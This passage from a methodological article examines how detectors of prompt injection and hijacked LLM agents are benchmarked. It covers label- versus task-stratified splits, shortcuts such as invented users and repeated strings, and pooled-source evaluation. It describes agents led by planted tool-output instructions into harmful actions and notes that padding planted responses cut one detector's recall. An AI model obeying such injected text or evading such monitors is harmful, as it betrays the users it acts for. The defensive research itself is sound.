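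Five authors reviewed all 1,000 sessions, with two reviewers for each. They changed only five safe or unsafe verdicts but corrected 165 of the finer labels. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to object. In a separate study of 50 unsafe sessions, three annotators matched the final label in 84.7% of cases for both risk source and harm, but only 67.3% for failure mode. The safe or unsafe verdicts seem fairly reliable, but even people have trouble telling failure modes apart.

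### Guard models on ATBench's two releases

The first release, in January 2026, had 500 sessions, half of them safe. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used it to test guard models, which are language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The April release has 1,000 sessions, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. The average session length rose from about 1,520 to 3,950 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), although the number of turns stayed at about nine.

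Recall here refers to unsafe sessions. GPT-5.2 is a general model, included for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy, 500 sessions | Recall, 500 sessions | Accuracy, 1,000 sessions | Recall, 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 53.3% | 6.8% | 53.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 55.3% | 10.8% | 51.5% | 0.4% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.0% | 58.4% | 62.5% | 81.4% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 92.8% | 95.6% | 64.0% | 88.9% |
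| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.3% |

LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3-Guard miss almost all of the unsafe sessions, and their accuracy is close to 50% only because half of the sessions are safe. Their developers built them for conversations, and their standard prompts are written for classifying the last message. If the agent makes a harmful payment in the middle of a session and ends with a polite summary, the message to be classified is the summary.

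The large drop for AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B comes mostly from false alarms. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 25 of the 250 safe sessions (10%) in the January release, but about 300 of the 503 (60%) in the April release. An operator who relied on the January result would have badly underestimated the number of interrupted tasks.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the wider range of tools, longer sessions and delayed risks. They report that AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B reached 98%, 76% and 100% accuracy on three difficult subsets. These subsets seem to contain only unsafe sessions, since Qwen3-Guard, which flags almost nothing, scored 0% on all three. The subset scores therefore cannot explain the false alarms on safe sessions.

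The detector's training data may also explain its lower score on the new release. *AgentDoG* says that the same procedure generated the detector's training sessions and the January benchmark, although the two had no tools in common. The detector may have learned patterns from that procedure that no longer held in April. The published scores can't distinguish this from a real increase in difficulty. However, Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better on the new release, going from 75.6% to 76.4%.

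### Harmless instructions in tool outputs

A detector that screens tool outputs before the agent reads them also has to deal with harmless instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". This advice is an instruction, but it helps with the task the user requested.

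Jia and colleagues therefore sort inputs into three categories:

- **Misaligned instruction:** the text tries to override the intended task, for example by telling the writing assistant to send the document to a stranger.
- **Aligned instruction:** the text contains an instruction that fits the task, like the advice from the grammar checker.
- **No instruction:** the text only provides information, such as the number of spelling errors.

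If a benchmark has only the first and third categories, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging every command. Once deployed, that detector would also block installation guides, recipes and error messages that suggest a fix. The category also depends on the user's request. "Delete the old files" in a maintenance guide may be aligned if the user asked the agent to follow the guide, but misaligned if the user asked only for a summary. A detector that reads only the tool output can't always make this distinction.

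Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples for eight application domains with ten agents each. For indirect injection, each agent has about 200 misaligned, 100 aligned and 100 non-instruction outputs, which makes roughly 32,000 across all 80 agents. They created the misaligned outputs by adding an injected instruction to a benign output or replacing parts of it. They also built a set in which the user attacks the system's instructions.

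Jia and colleagues tested five existing detection methods on indirect injection. Prompt-Guard2 had a false-positive rate of zero to two decimal places, but missed between 70% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the domain. DataSentinel had false-positive rates of 46% and 48% in the language and entertainment domains, and at most 6% in the other six. AlignSentinel, which they trained on their own data, had error rates of at most 1%, but its training and test examples came from the same generator.

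The reported false-positive rates combine aligned instructions with outputs that contain no instruction, so they don't show how many of DataSentinel's false alarms came from harmless instructions, the problem the benchmark was designed to measure. A separate rate for each benign category would show this. AgentDrift reports separate rates for benign sessions, hard negatives and failed attacks.

### What generated sessions can test

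In a generated session, the builder decides in advance whether the agent follows the planted text, so the data provide no evidence about how often agents obey or how they usually react.

This also affects the wording of the sessions. Pinjari and Saint-Germain required the agent's written thoughts in a failed attack to give a specific reason for refusing, and these explanations average 54 words. In a full hijack, the thoughts must show that the agent believes the attacker. A real agent may ignore planted text without comment, and many systems don't log an agent's thoughts at all. DriftNet takes the thoughts as input, so its lack of false alarms on failed attacks may depend partly on these explanations. Training a classifier on the thoughts alone would show how much they reveal about an attack's outcome.

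People can check whether a session seems plausible. Three graduate students gave a sample of ATBench sessions an average of 4.09 out of 5 for realism. They rated the users' requests slightly lower than the rest, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because generated users tend to put all the background into one message. Such ratings are a limited test, because someone who rates individual sessions is unlikely to notice that the same audit address occurs in a quarter of a dataset's attacks.

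Testing on data from another source is more informative. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on another 2,000 generated sessions and tested it on R-Judge, which they describe as a benchmark of real agent records. Its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, and this is one model on one benchmark, but the result suggests that a detector can learn something from generated sessions that applies to other data.

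A study that Zavrak cites as "Temporal Attack Patterns" used about 35,000 synthetic traces and had a false-positive rate of 66.7% on benign data. To find out whether the synthetic data caused the false positives, a researcher would have to train the same detector on recorded benign runs and compare the false-positive rates.

Generated data are better for finding a detector's weaknesses than for predicting its performance. If a detector flags a colleague's ordinary request because it mentions an audit, it will probably make the same mistake with real email. A high score is much weaker evidence of how a detector will perform in real use, since a lookup of invented users classified 86% of AgentDrift's test sessions correctly without reading any tool calls.

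## Splitting by label and splitting by task

The lookup of invented users works because nearly every user in AgentDrift's test data also appears in its training data. Tasks can overlap in the same way. RAS-Eval has up to eight benign sessions and often dozens of attacked ones per task. If a researcher splits a task's sessions between the training and test data, a detector can score well by recognising the task instead of the attack. How the researcher divides the sessions determines how much of this task memorisation is possible.

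### Two meanings of "stratified"

A label-stratified split gives every part the same share of attacks. With the proportions that Zavrak uses, the procedure is:

1. Separate the attacked sessions from the benign ones.
2. Shuffle each group.
3. Put 70% of each group in the training data, 10% in the validation data and 20% in the test data.

A task-stratified split keeps all sessions of a task together:

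1. List the distinct tasks.
2. Shuffle the list.
3. Assign 70% of the tasks to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing.
4. Put every session in the part to which its task belongs.

In "label-stratified", "stratified" has its usual statistical meaning, that each class makes up the same share of every part, but in "task-stratified" it means that the parts have no tasks in common. Zavrak also calls the second kind a "task-disjoint" split, a term that is harder to misread.

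Splitting by task can leave the parts with unequal shares of attacks, because some tasks have far more attacks than others. In one of Zavrak's runs, the 16 test tasks had 661 attacked sessions, whereas a label-stratified fifth of RAS-Eval would have had about 759. Precision, F1 and AUPRC depend on the share of attacks, so a researcher should report it for each part. The researcher can also draw many random assignments of tasks and keep one with similar shares, as long as they choose it before seeing any detector's scores.

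### A detector that recognises only the task

Suppose task P has 90 attacked sessions and 10 benign ones, and task Q has 10 attacked and 90 benign. A detector ignores everything about a session except its task, and uses that task's attack rate in the training data as the score. If a label-stratified split puts a fifth of the sessions in the test data, the typical result is:

| Task | Detector's score | Attacked test sessions | Benign test sessions |
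|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Q | 0.1 | 2 | 18 |

Pairing each of the 20 attacked sessions with each of the 20 benign ones gives 400 pairs. In 18 × 18 = 324 of them, the attacked session comes from P and the benign one from Q, so the attacked session scores higher. In 72 pairs, both sessions come from the same task and tie. In the other 4, the benign session scores higher. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (324 + 36)/400 = 0.90.

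The same detector has no attack rate for tasks R and S, which were absent from training, so it gives every session from those tasks the same score. Every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.50.

RAS-Eval's attack rate also varies by task, because tasks with more tools have more attacks. With eight benign sessions per task, the attack rate is 27% for a one-tool task with all 3 possible attacks and 89% for a three-tool task with all 63. Splitting by task wouldn't fully remove this shortcut, because a detector could still count the different tools in a session. In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of these one-tool and three-tool tasks, where agents always call all of a task's tools, that count alone would give an AUROC of 0.73 on unseen tasks.

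A researcher can check for both shortcuts by comparing attacked sessions only with benign sessions of the same task. For P and Q, all 72 such pairs are tied, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50 even on the label-stratified split.

### Zavrak's comparison of the two splits

Zavrak trained detectors on two kinds of features. The metadata features are each call's tool name, response length and argument fingerprint. The content features are sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, computes one embedding for the arguments and one for the response. It processes only the first 512 characters of each, so an instruction further down in a long web page does not affect the embedding.

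Three of the detectors are graph neural networks (GAT, GCN and GraphSAGE). They treat each call as a node in a graph and link two calls if they are consecutive or if text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. Zavrak also trained a plain neural network that doesn't use the links, and four standard classifiers on embeddings pooled over the whole session.

For the comparison of splits, Zavrak used GAT on RAS-Eval, with the 70/10/20 proportions and three random seeds. The average AUROC was:

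| Features | Label-stratified | Task-stratified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Zavrak concludes that detectors that use metadata features memorise which tools belong to which task, whereas content features capture differences between benign and attacked sessions that carry over to new tasks.

The choice of classifier also affected results on unseen tasks. With content features, the four neural networks had AUROCs between 0.891 and 0.917. Two tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, did better, with XGBoost at 0.975 and random forest at 0.974. The much simpler logistic regression matched the best graph network at 0.917, so the links between calls seem to add little on this dataset. Zavrak doesn't report the tree ensembles on a label-stratified split of RAS-Eval, so it is unknown whether their AUROC would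 drop more or less than GAT's when the tasks are new.

The recall figures for attacks on both texts and on arguments alone come from GraphSAGE with content features, on the unseen tasks of a single seed. The same run included attacks on responses alone:

| What the attack changes | Test sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

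Zavrak suggests that attacks that change both the arguments and the response are the easiest to detect because two texts deviate from normal instead of one. The altered response seems to explain most of the higher recall, since changing the arguments as well adds only five percentage points. That difference could be chance, as the smaller group has 77 sessions. Overall recall in this run was also about 82%, above the 77% average over the three seeds.

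### How much of the drop is memorisation

The fall in the metadata score from 0.898 to 0.640 is the most striking result in Zavrak's study but also the least certain. The standard deviation was 0.106 over three runs, so a conventional 95% interval for the average is about 0.38 to 0.90, which just includes the label-stratified score. The fall for content features is smaller but much better supported. Their standard deviation was 0.023, so the interval is about 0.83 to 0.95, well below the label-stratified score of 0.992.

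The paper attributes the task-stratified score of 0.640 to GAT in its comparison of splits, but to GraphSAGE in another table. The two networks may have scored the same by coincidence, or one table may name the wrong network. If GraphSAGE produced the task-stratified score and GAT the label-stratified one, the drop of 0.258 would include the effect of changing the network. That effect probably wouldn't explain most of the drop, because the two networks differ by only 0.026 with content features.

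Even the content result depends on which tasks are in the test data. Zavrak also ran GAT in five-fold cross-validation, which divides the tasks into five groups and tests on each group in turn. With content features and all labels, the AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.944 instead of 0.891, which would make the fall from 0.992 about half as large. The detectors in cross-validation may have had somewhat more training data, but with only 80 tasks, the choice of 16 for testing can easily make this much difference.

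The experiment can't separate the effect of task memorisation from the effect of losing familiar tools. RAS-Eval's tasks use different tools, so removing a task from the training data may also remove a tool. The metadata features have one input per tool name. If a tool never occurs in training, the detector has no useful weight for that tool's input and can score poorly even if it never memorised a task.

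*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found that unfamiliar tools can cause a drop of this size on their own. The researchers hid the tool names in AgentDrift's test sessions without changing the tasks. The AUROC of a recurrent neural network, which reads the calls in order, fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and the network's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

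Replacing a random 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training partly fixed the problem. The same network then fell only to 0.794 with all names hidden, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. If Zavrak's metadata detector improved as much with this change, lost tools would be the better explanation for much of its drop.

A more direct test would be a detector that receives only the task's identifier. If it scored close to 0.898 on the label-stratified split, task identity alone would be enough to explain the metadata result. Zavrak did not run this test, although it would need only a table of each task's attack rate. The within-task AUROC would also help, because a detector may have learned more than attack rates. For example, it may have learned what a normal response to a particular calendar query looks like, which is knowledge about the task but also a legitimate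 way to notice a falsified response. The table would have a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.50, because it gives every example of a task the same score.

I therefore wouldn't use the two differences in Zavrak's table to measure how much a detector memorises from each kind of feature. The content detector's score starts so close to 1 that any inflation would look small. On new tasks, the share of pairs it put in the wrong order rose about 14-fold, compared with 3.5-fold for the metadata detector.

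### AgentDrift's two splits

AgentDrift comes with both kinds of split. For the stratified split, Pinjari and Saint-Germain shuffled the sessions within each combination of category and domain, and put 70% in training, 15% in validation and 15% in testing. In the task-disjoint split, 35 of the 250 tasks occur only in the test data.

They tested their six-feature logistic regression on both. This simple baseline did slightly better on unseen tasks:

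| | Stratified split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Test sessions | 1,881 | 1,722 |
| Share attacked | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| Precision | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Recall | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| F1 | 0.647 | 0.678 |

Unseen tasks therefore don't always lower a score, but the increase doesn't mean that they are easier. The task-disjoint test set has a slightly larger share of full hijacks, which this baseline detects best. If the baseline's recall on each attack pattern had stayed the same, the different mix of patterns would have raised overall recall from 55.4% to 56.8%, a little over half of the increase. The rest of the increase is small enough to be chance.

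The baseline is also a poor test of task memorisation because it has almost no way to recognise a task. None of its six features contains the user's request or the names of individual tools.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that do receive tool names. A logistic regression on tool counts and general behaviour had an AUROC 0.023 higher on unseen tasks than on the stratified split, while the recurrent network's was 0.020 lower. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The recurrent network's true drop could still be as large as 0.054, since 35 test tasks give only a rough estimate. A logistic regression on tool counts alone, the closest counterpart to Zavrak's metadata, had an AUROC of 0.777 on the stratified split and 0.788 on unseen tasks.

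Two features of AgentDrift probably explain the difference from RAS-Eval. Abbasi and colleagues point out that all tasks in a domain use the same set of tools, so a detector sees every tool in training whichever split the researcher uses. Attack rates should also be fairly similar across tasks, because Pinjari and Saint-Germain drew the tasks for every kind of session from one shared pool, and 248 of the 250 occur in all four categories. A detector would therefore gain little from recognising a task.

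Giving every task the same ratio of attacked to benign sessions should make a dataset less sensitive to the split, because a table of per-task attack rates would then be useless on any split. RAS-Eval could get closer to a uniform ratio by sampling a fixed number of attacks per task instead of keeping every combination, but it would then have far fewer attacks.

### DriftNet and what its training and test data share

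Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested DriftNet only on the task-disjoint split. For each step, the detector receives an embedding of the tool name, the agent's thoughts, the arguments and the response, along with four numbers indicating whether the arguments contain addresses or links from outside the user's known contacts. A small transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use, processes all steps together.

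DriftNet was evaluated once on the test data, using the configuration that performed best out of 20 on the validation data. Testing only once avoids adjusting the detector until its test score looks good. DriftNet caught 763 of the 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms on 947 sessions without attacks, for an F1 of 0.983. It identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked sessions.

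Its advantage over the simple baseline was largest for attacks that affect only one or two steps:

| Kind of session | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Failed attack | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard negative | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Benign | 9.0% | 1.5% |

Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this advantage to reading the steps as a sequence. But the baseline also lacks almost all of the text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sequence. Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word frequencies, without any information about the order of the steps. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the stratified split, and between 0.980 and 0.996 when they held out each domain in turn, with all its tasks and tools. A detector apparently doesn't need the sequence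 to separate AgentDrift's classes, although labelling individual steps is a different problem.

The word-frequency result also indicates how much the training and test data still have in common after they are split by task. The same language model wrote both parts, and each category's instructions affected the wording. Abbasi and colleagues found the string "2026" in 74% of benign training sessions and 85% of failed attacks, but in only 5% of attacked sessions and none of the hard negatives. The year has nothing to do with whether the agent obeyed an attacker, yet it is an equally useful clue for a detector on tasks absent from its training data.

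Tool response length is another such clue. Responses in attacked sessions tend to be short, even at steps where nothing is wrong. Abbasi and colleagues built their own version of DriftNet's architecture because its code and weights were not public. When they added 1,200 characters to the planted response in each attacked test session, recall fell from 79.6% to 53.1%. An attacker controls that text and could easily make it longer, although Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether agents would still obey the padded instructions.

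Attack wording overlaps as well, since holding out tasks doesn't keep the frequently repeated audit address out of either part.

The training and test sets also still share invented users. The lookup that predicts a session's label from its user was right for 86.9% of the task-disjoint test sessions, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common class. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that DriftNet's session verdicts may benefit from this overlap, because the embeddings include names and addresses. They argue that the step labels can't benefit, since a user's identity doesn't determine where an injection occurs.

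That argument seems too strong, because most invented users outside the email domain appear in only one kind of session, and each kind has a usual injection step. If a user appears only in full hijacks, a model can guess step 3 and be right for 91% of the full hijacks in the dataset. DriftNet locates the injection more accurately than that, so this shortcut can't explain the whole result, but it could explain a large part of it.

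Abbasi and colleagues made new splits in which no invented user appears in both the training and test data. They found no statistically distinguishable decrease in AUROC in 25 combinations of detector and split. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the detectors ignore the users, because a detector that loses one shortcut can rely on others if they also separate the classes. Masking the users' details, anonymising names or removing digits changed the word-frequency detector's AUROC by at most 0.001, so even removing "2026" made almost no difference.

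### Choosing what to keep apart

A task is only one possible grouping key, the property that decides which sessions have to stay in the same part. The right key depends on what will be new when the detector is in use:

| Grouping key | Sessions that stay together | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (label-stratified) | No restriction | Does the detector work on new sessions of known tasks? |
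| Task | All sessions of one task | Does it work on new tasks? |
| Template | All tasks that differ only in details such as names or amounts | Does it work on new kinds of request? |
| Attack text | All attacks with the same wording | Does it work on attacks with new wording? |
| Tool | All sessions that use the same tool | Does it still work after someone gives the agent new tools? |
| Model | All sessions from the same agent model | Does it still work after a change of model? |

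Grouping by task identifier is too weak if a dataset contains many variants of one request. "Pay Jamie $31" and "Pay Stephen $50" may have different identifiers but follow the same template. *FocusMem* (2026), a study of memory for agents that operate websites, therefore checks the task identifier, the annotated instance and the instruction with its variable details normalised. It excludes from training any session that matches an evaluation task on any of the three. The 3,734 paraphrased prompts in Agent-Sentry's dataset need similar treatment, since each is the same request as its original in different words.

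Splitting by attack text matters most when a dataset has many tasks but few attack wordings. Abbasi and colleagues trained a word-frequency detector on recorded AgentDojo runs, and it had an AUROC of 0.996 on runs with other user tasks. They then found that five fixed strings from the attacks occur in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the benign ones. A rule that searches for these strings has an AUROC of 0.998 without any training. Grouping by user task doesn't stop the same strings from appearing in both the training and test sets, and grouping by the attacker's goal wouldn't either if the same strings surround every goal, so the researcher has to hold out the wording itself.

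Benign sessions have no attack text, so a researcher who groups attacks by wording must group benign sessions by something else, usually the task. Splitting by both wording and task creates mixed cases, in which only one of the two is new. Suppose a dataset combines ten tasks with ten attack wordings, and the researcher holds out two of each. Of the 100 combinations, 64 are available for training and 4 have both a new task and a new wording. The other 32 are mixed, with 16 that have only a new task and 16 that have only a new wording.

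The mixed cases are useful as additional test sets. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that make a model reveal its system prompt or retrieved documents, has four test sets: one with familiar protected content and attack templates, one with new content, one with new templates, and one where both are new. If a detector does well on new content but badly on new templates, its developer knows that the training data need more varied attacks. A single test set where both are new would show the poor result without the reason.

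Tools are harder to keep apart. If one task uses a calendar and a mailbox, and another uses the mailbox and a file store, both must go in the same part of the split. A third task that uses the file store must join them, and most of the dataset may soon be in one group. A researcher can instead hold out a whole domain, if domains have separate tools, or hide tool names at test time, as Abbasi and colleagues did. In their domain tests, the recurrent network scored between 0.639 and 0.736, while the score of a detector that used only general behaviour, such as the number of calls, hardly fell.

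Holding out a model requires both benign and attacked sessions from several models. RAS-Eval has attacks on only one model, so it can't be split by model. Pooled datasets also allow a split by data source.

The validation data should be grouped the same way as the test data. If the test tasks are new but the validation tasks also appear in the training data, early stopping may select a version of the detector that has memorised the training tasks. Zavrak's procedure avoids this by reserving 10% of the tasks for validation.

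Whichever key is used to split the data, the number of groups limits the precision of the result more than the number of sessions does. With 16 tasks, a test set of 780 sessions may give little more information about new tasks than one of 200. Abbasi and colleagues account for this by resampling whole tasks when they compute confidence intervals for unseen tasks. Resampling individual sessions would usually make the intervals too narrow.

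The effect of a split also depends on the detector, even with the same data. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar comparison for detectors of false statements by language models. Allowing answers to the same question in both training and test data raised AUROC by an amount that ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 13, depending on the detector. A correction measured on one detector therefore can't be applied to another detector's score.

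### When every session has its own task

In ATBench, each session has its own request, so grouping by task puts one session in each group, and splitting by task has the same effect as splitting the sessions at random. Zavrak therefore uses a label-stratified split for ATBench. GraphSAGE's AUROC of 0.762 on this split is a score on new tasks, as long as the sessions really differ from each other.

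That condition needs checking, because a generator can write the same scenario many times with different details. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) admits a collection of prompts only if at most 5% of them share a run of 13 words with the other collections and at most 5% have a near-duplicate there. It defines a near-duplicate as a prompt with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85.

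A researcher could adapt these measures to form groups within one dataset:

1. Compare every pair of user requests by shared wording and by embedding similarity.
2. Link two sessions if either measure exceeds its limit.
3. Treat all sessions connected by links, directly or through others, as one task.
4. Split the data by these groups.

Comparing requests is safer than comparing whole sessions, because ordinary tool output contains a lot of repeated text. The choice of similarity limit is somewhat arbitrary. A low limit may connect half the dataset into one group, and a high one may miss paraphrases, so it makes sense to try several and report how the score changes.

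For ATBench, Li and colleagues wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so a random split can put the unsafe version in the training data and the safe version in the test data. A detector that had memorised the scenario would then tend to give the wrong answer, so this overlap might lower the score instead of raising it. Keeping both versions in the same part of the split avoids the problem, if the released data show which versions belong together.

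If no reasonable groups exist, the researcher can still use a label-stratified split, report the overlap measures next to the score, and test on a second dataset.

### When a label-stratified score is the right one

Some agents do the same few jobs every day. A company might use one to match invoices with orders, and train a detector on past sessions of that job. The next session will involve the same task, so the detector can legitimately use what it has learned about normal invoices, suppliers and tool calls. For this company, a label-stratified score is more relevant than a score on unseen tasks, which could make a useful detector look worse than it is.

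A label-stratified score is only valid if what the detector learned about each task remains true in use. The detector may learn what a normal invoice session looks like, which may stay the same for months. It may also learn each task's attack rate, but in RAS-Eval that rate comes from the number of ways to combine the task's templates and doesn't predict how often anyone will attack that task at a particular company. Either kind of knowledge can produce a high score. The within-task AUROC removes the benefit of knowing the attack rates and keeps the benefit of knowing what is normal, so it is probably the better measure for a fixed set of tasks.

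Many operators run a mix of regular tasks and new ones each month. They can compute recall and the false-positive rate separately for known and new tasks, then weight them by how often each kind of task occurs. If 80% of benign sessions belong to known tasks with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 20% belong to new tasks with a rate of 10%, the overall rate is 2.8%, and new tasks cause over 70% of the false alarms. If the records have reliable dates, a split by date would reproduce this mix without anyone having to estimate it.

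## Pooling sources and testing on a source never seen

The splits compared so far mostly take their training and test data from one dataset. But a deployed detector receives sessions from agents, tools and attackers that no dataset includes. Researchers try to approximate these conditions by pooling several datasets into a combined-source benchmark, or by keeping one dataset out of training and testing on it. In most pools, every source supplies both training and test data, so a high score does not show that a detector will work on a new source.

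### How to assemble a combined-source benchmark

The work has five steps:

1. Convert all sources to a common format.
2. Map their labels to one definition of an attack.
3. Remove duplicates within and between sources.
4. Cap the number of examples from each source, so that the largest doesn't dominate.
5. Balance attacked and benign examples within each source.

Converting sources to a common format means dropping any information that some of them lack. RAS-Eval follows the MCP format, while ATBench's sessions also contain the agent's reasoning and final reply, as Li and colleagues describe. Zavrak kept only the tool calls, with their names, arguments and responses. This excluded one safe ATBench session, which had no tool calls.

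Conversion can also introduce errors that affect some sources more than others. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues matched each AgentDojo call to its response by an identifier. That identifier is empty in Gemini runs and repeated in some GPT runs, so some steps were paired with another step's response. They now match calls and responses by position. They also drop runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removes 38% of benign runs but only 3% of compromised ones, because benign runs tend to be shorter.

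Labels are harder to reconcile than formats. RAS-Eval's "attacked" label covers failed attacks, while ATBench's "unsafe" label leaves out resisted injections but includes the agent's own mistakes. Zavrak pooled the two without changing the labels. A stricter builder could keep only the ATBench sessions that fit the definition, but few would remain. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) counts only 168 of the 497 unsafe sessions as carrying one of ATBench's prompt-injection labels. Pooling also usually means losing the labels on individual steps. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that ATBench has none, so a pool of ATBench and AgentDrift could only have labels for whole sessions.

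In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, pooled data on a larger scale, combining 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 examples, including Mosscap, a collection of 224,000 attempts to extract a password. Of the examples, 10.5% had exact duplicates in another dataset, and all of these were benign, such as common instructions and email headers.

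If half the sessions from every source are attacked, knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. A builder can balance the classes within each source by discarding surplus examples or, as Jiao and Anderson do, by weighting the training examples so that both classes of every source count equally.

Neither method works for a source with only one class. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore uses an LLM to rewrite each email in an attack-only collection without the injection, which gives 272 attacked and 272 benign emails. The two emails in each pair have the same subject matter, but only the benign one was rewritten by an LLM, so a detector might learn to recognise the LLM's style.

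### Zavrak's pool of three sources

Zavrak combined RAS-Eval, ATBench and mcpbench, the collection of ordinary agent runs with no attacks. The table gives the make-up of the pool and the scores of GraphSAGE, one of Zavrak's graph networks, with content features:

| Source | Benign | Attacked | Share attacked | Split | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 86% | By task | 0.917 | 0.974 |
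| ATBench | 502 | 497 | 50% | By label | 0.762 | 0.758 |
| mcpbench | 832 | 0 | 0% | Not tested alone | – | – |
| Pool | 1,939 | 4,294 | 69% | By label | 0.971 | 0.987 |

The network scores higher on the pool than on either of the datasets that supply the pool's attacks. This may be partly because the pool's label-stratified split lets RAS-Eval tasks appear in both training and test data. The sources also differ greatly in their share of attacks, so recognising the source helps to predict the label.

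The session counts are enough to work out how much it could help, although Zavrak doesn't do this calculation. Suppose a detector knows only which source a session comes from, and uses that source's attack rate as the score. Every RAS-Eval session gets 0.86, every ATBench session 0.50 and every mcpbench session 0. There are 4,294 × 1,939 = 8,326,066 pairs of one attacked and one benign session:

| Attacked session from | Benign session from | Share of pairs | Order |
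|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | mcpbench | 37.9% | Correct |
| RAS-Eval | RAS-Eval | 27.6% | Tie |
| RAS-Eval | ATBench | 22.9% | Correct |
| ATBench | mcpbench | 5.0% | Correct |
| ATBench | RAS-Eval | 3.6% | Wrong |
| ATBench | ATBench | 3.0% | Tie |

Counting the correct pairs and half the ties gives an AUROC of about 0.81, without any information about what happened in a session. About 69% of the pairs compare sessions from different sources. Only 3% compare two ATBench sessions, so a detector whose AUROC within ATBench fell from 0.762 to 0.5, the level of guessing, would see its pooled AUROC drop by less than 0.01.

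A detector that separates the sources well but is otherwise no better than before would also be expected to score about the reported 0.971. If it ordered every cross-source pair correctly and kept its separate scores of 0.917 within RAS-Eval and 0.762 within ATBench, its AUROC on the pool would be 0.970. This doesn't prove that the network works this way. With overlapping tasks, it probably does better than 0.917 within RAS-Eval, and could then reach 0.971 despite some errors across sources.

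The false-positive rate fits the same explanation. GraphSAGE flagged 10.7% of benign sessions in RAS-Eval and 26.4% in ATBench. With these rates and no alarms on mcpbench, the pooled rate would be 10.2%, close to the reported 9.8%. Recall doesn't fit, because the values for the separate sources would give 75% on the pool, but GraphSAGE caught 92% of attacks. The overlapping tasks may account for much of the difference.

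Zavrak's experiments with fewer labels suggest that the pool contains something easy to learn. With 1% of the training labels, or about 50 sessions, a network reached an AUROC of 0.798 on the pool. On RAS-Eval it needed 10% of the labels, or about 350 sessions, to reach 0.800. The RAS-Eval test was harder because it used unseen tasks, but 0.798 is also close to the AUROC from knowing only a session's source.

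The pool's AUPRC of 0.987 should be read with the same care, because random scores would already give about 0.69. The detector that uses only the source would reach about 0.85, so much of the gain from 0.69 to 0.987 is possible without recognizing attacks.

Zavrak interprets the pooled result only as performance on a mixture of familiar sources. The paper warns that mcpbench's different agent framework may give the model source-specific cues, and it doesn't claim that pooling benign sessions improves detection. This interpretation seems right to me. I find it harder to agree with a later passage, which says the pool partly makes up for having only two research benchmarks, because the pool contains no attacks from outside those two.

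Anyone with the test predictions could remove the cross-source pairs by computing the AUROC separately for the RAS-Eval and ATBench sessions in the pool. This would show whether training on the pool helps within a source, but it wouldn't test performance on a new source.

### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) keeps an entire source out of training. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the score for dataset Dᵢ is

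LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is a detector trained on all the datasets except Dᵢ. The researcher repeats this for every dataset, which means training K detectors. The idea comes from research on domain generalisation, and Fomin applied it to detectors of malicious prompts.

Fomin's main detector is a logistic regression on a language model's activations as it processes a prompt. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), password extraction and injected emails. The only tool-use data are InjecAgent's simulated tool responses, so the results provide little direct evidence about recorded agent sessions.

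In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where every fold contains examples from every dataset, the detector on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Under LODO it had 0.912. The gap was at least as wide for two smaller models and similar for a larger one:

| Model whose activations the detector reads | Cross-validation | LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
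| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
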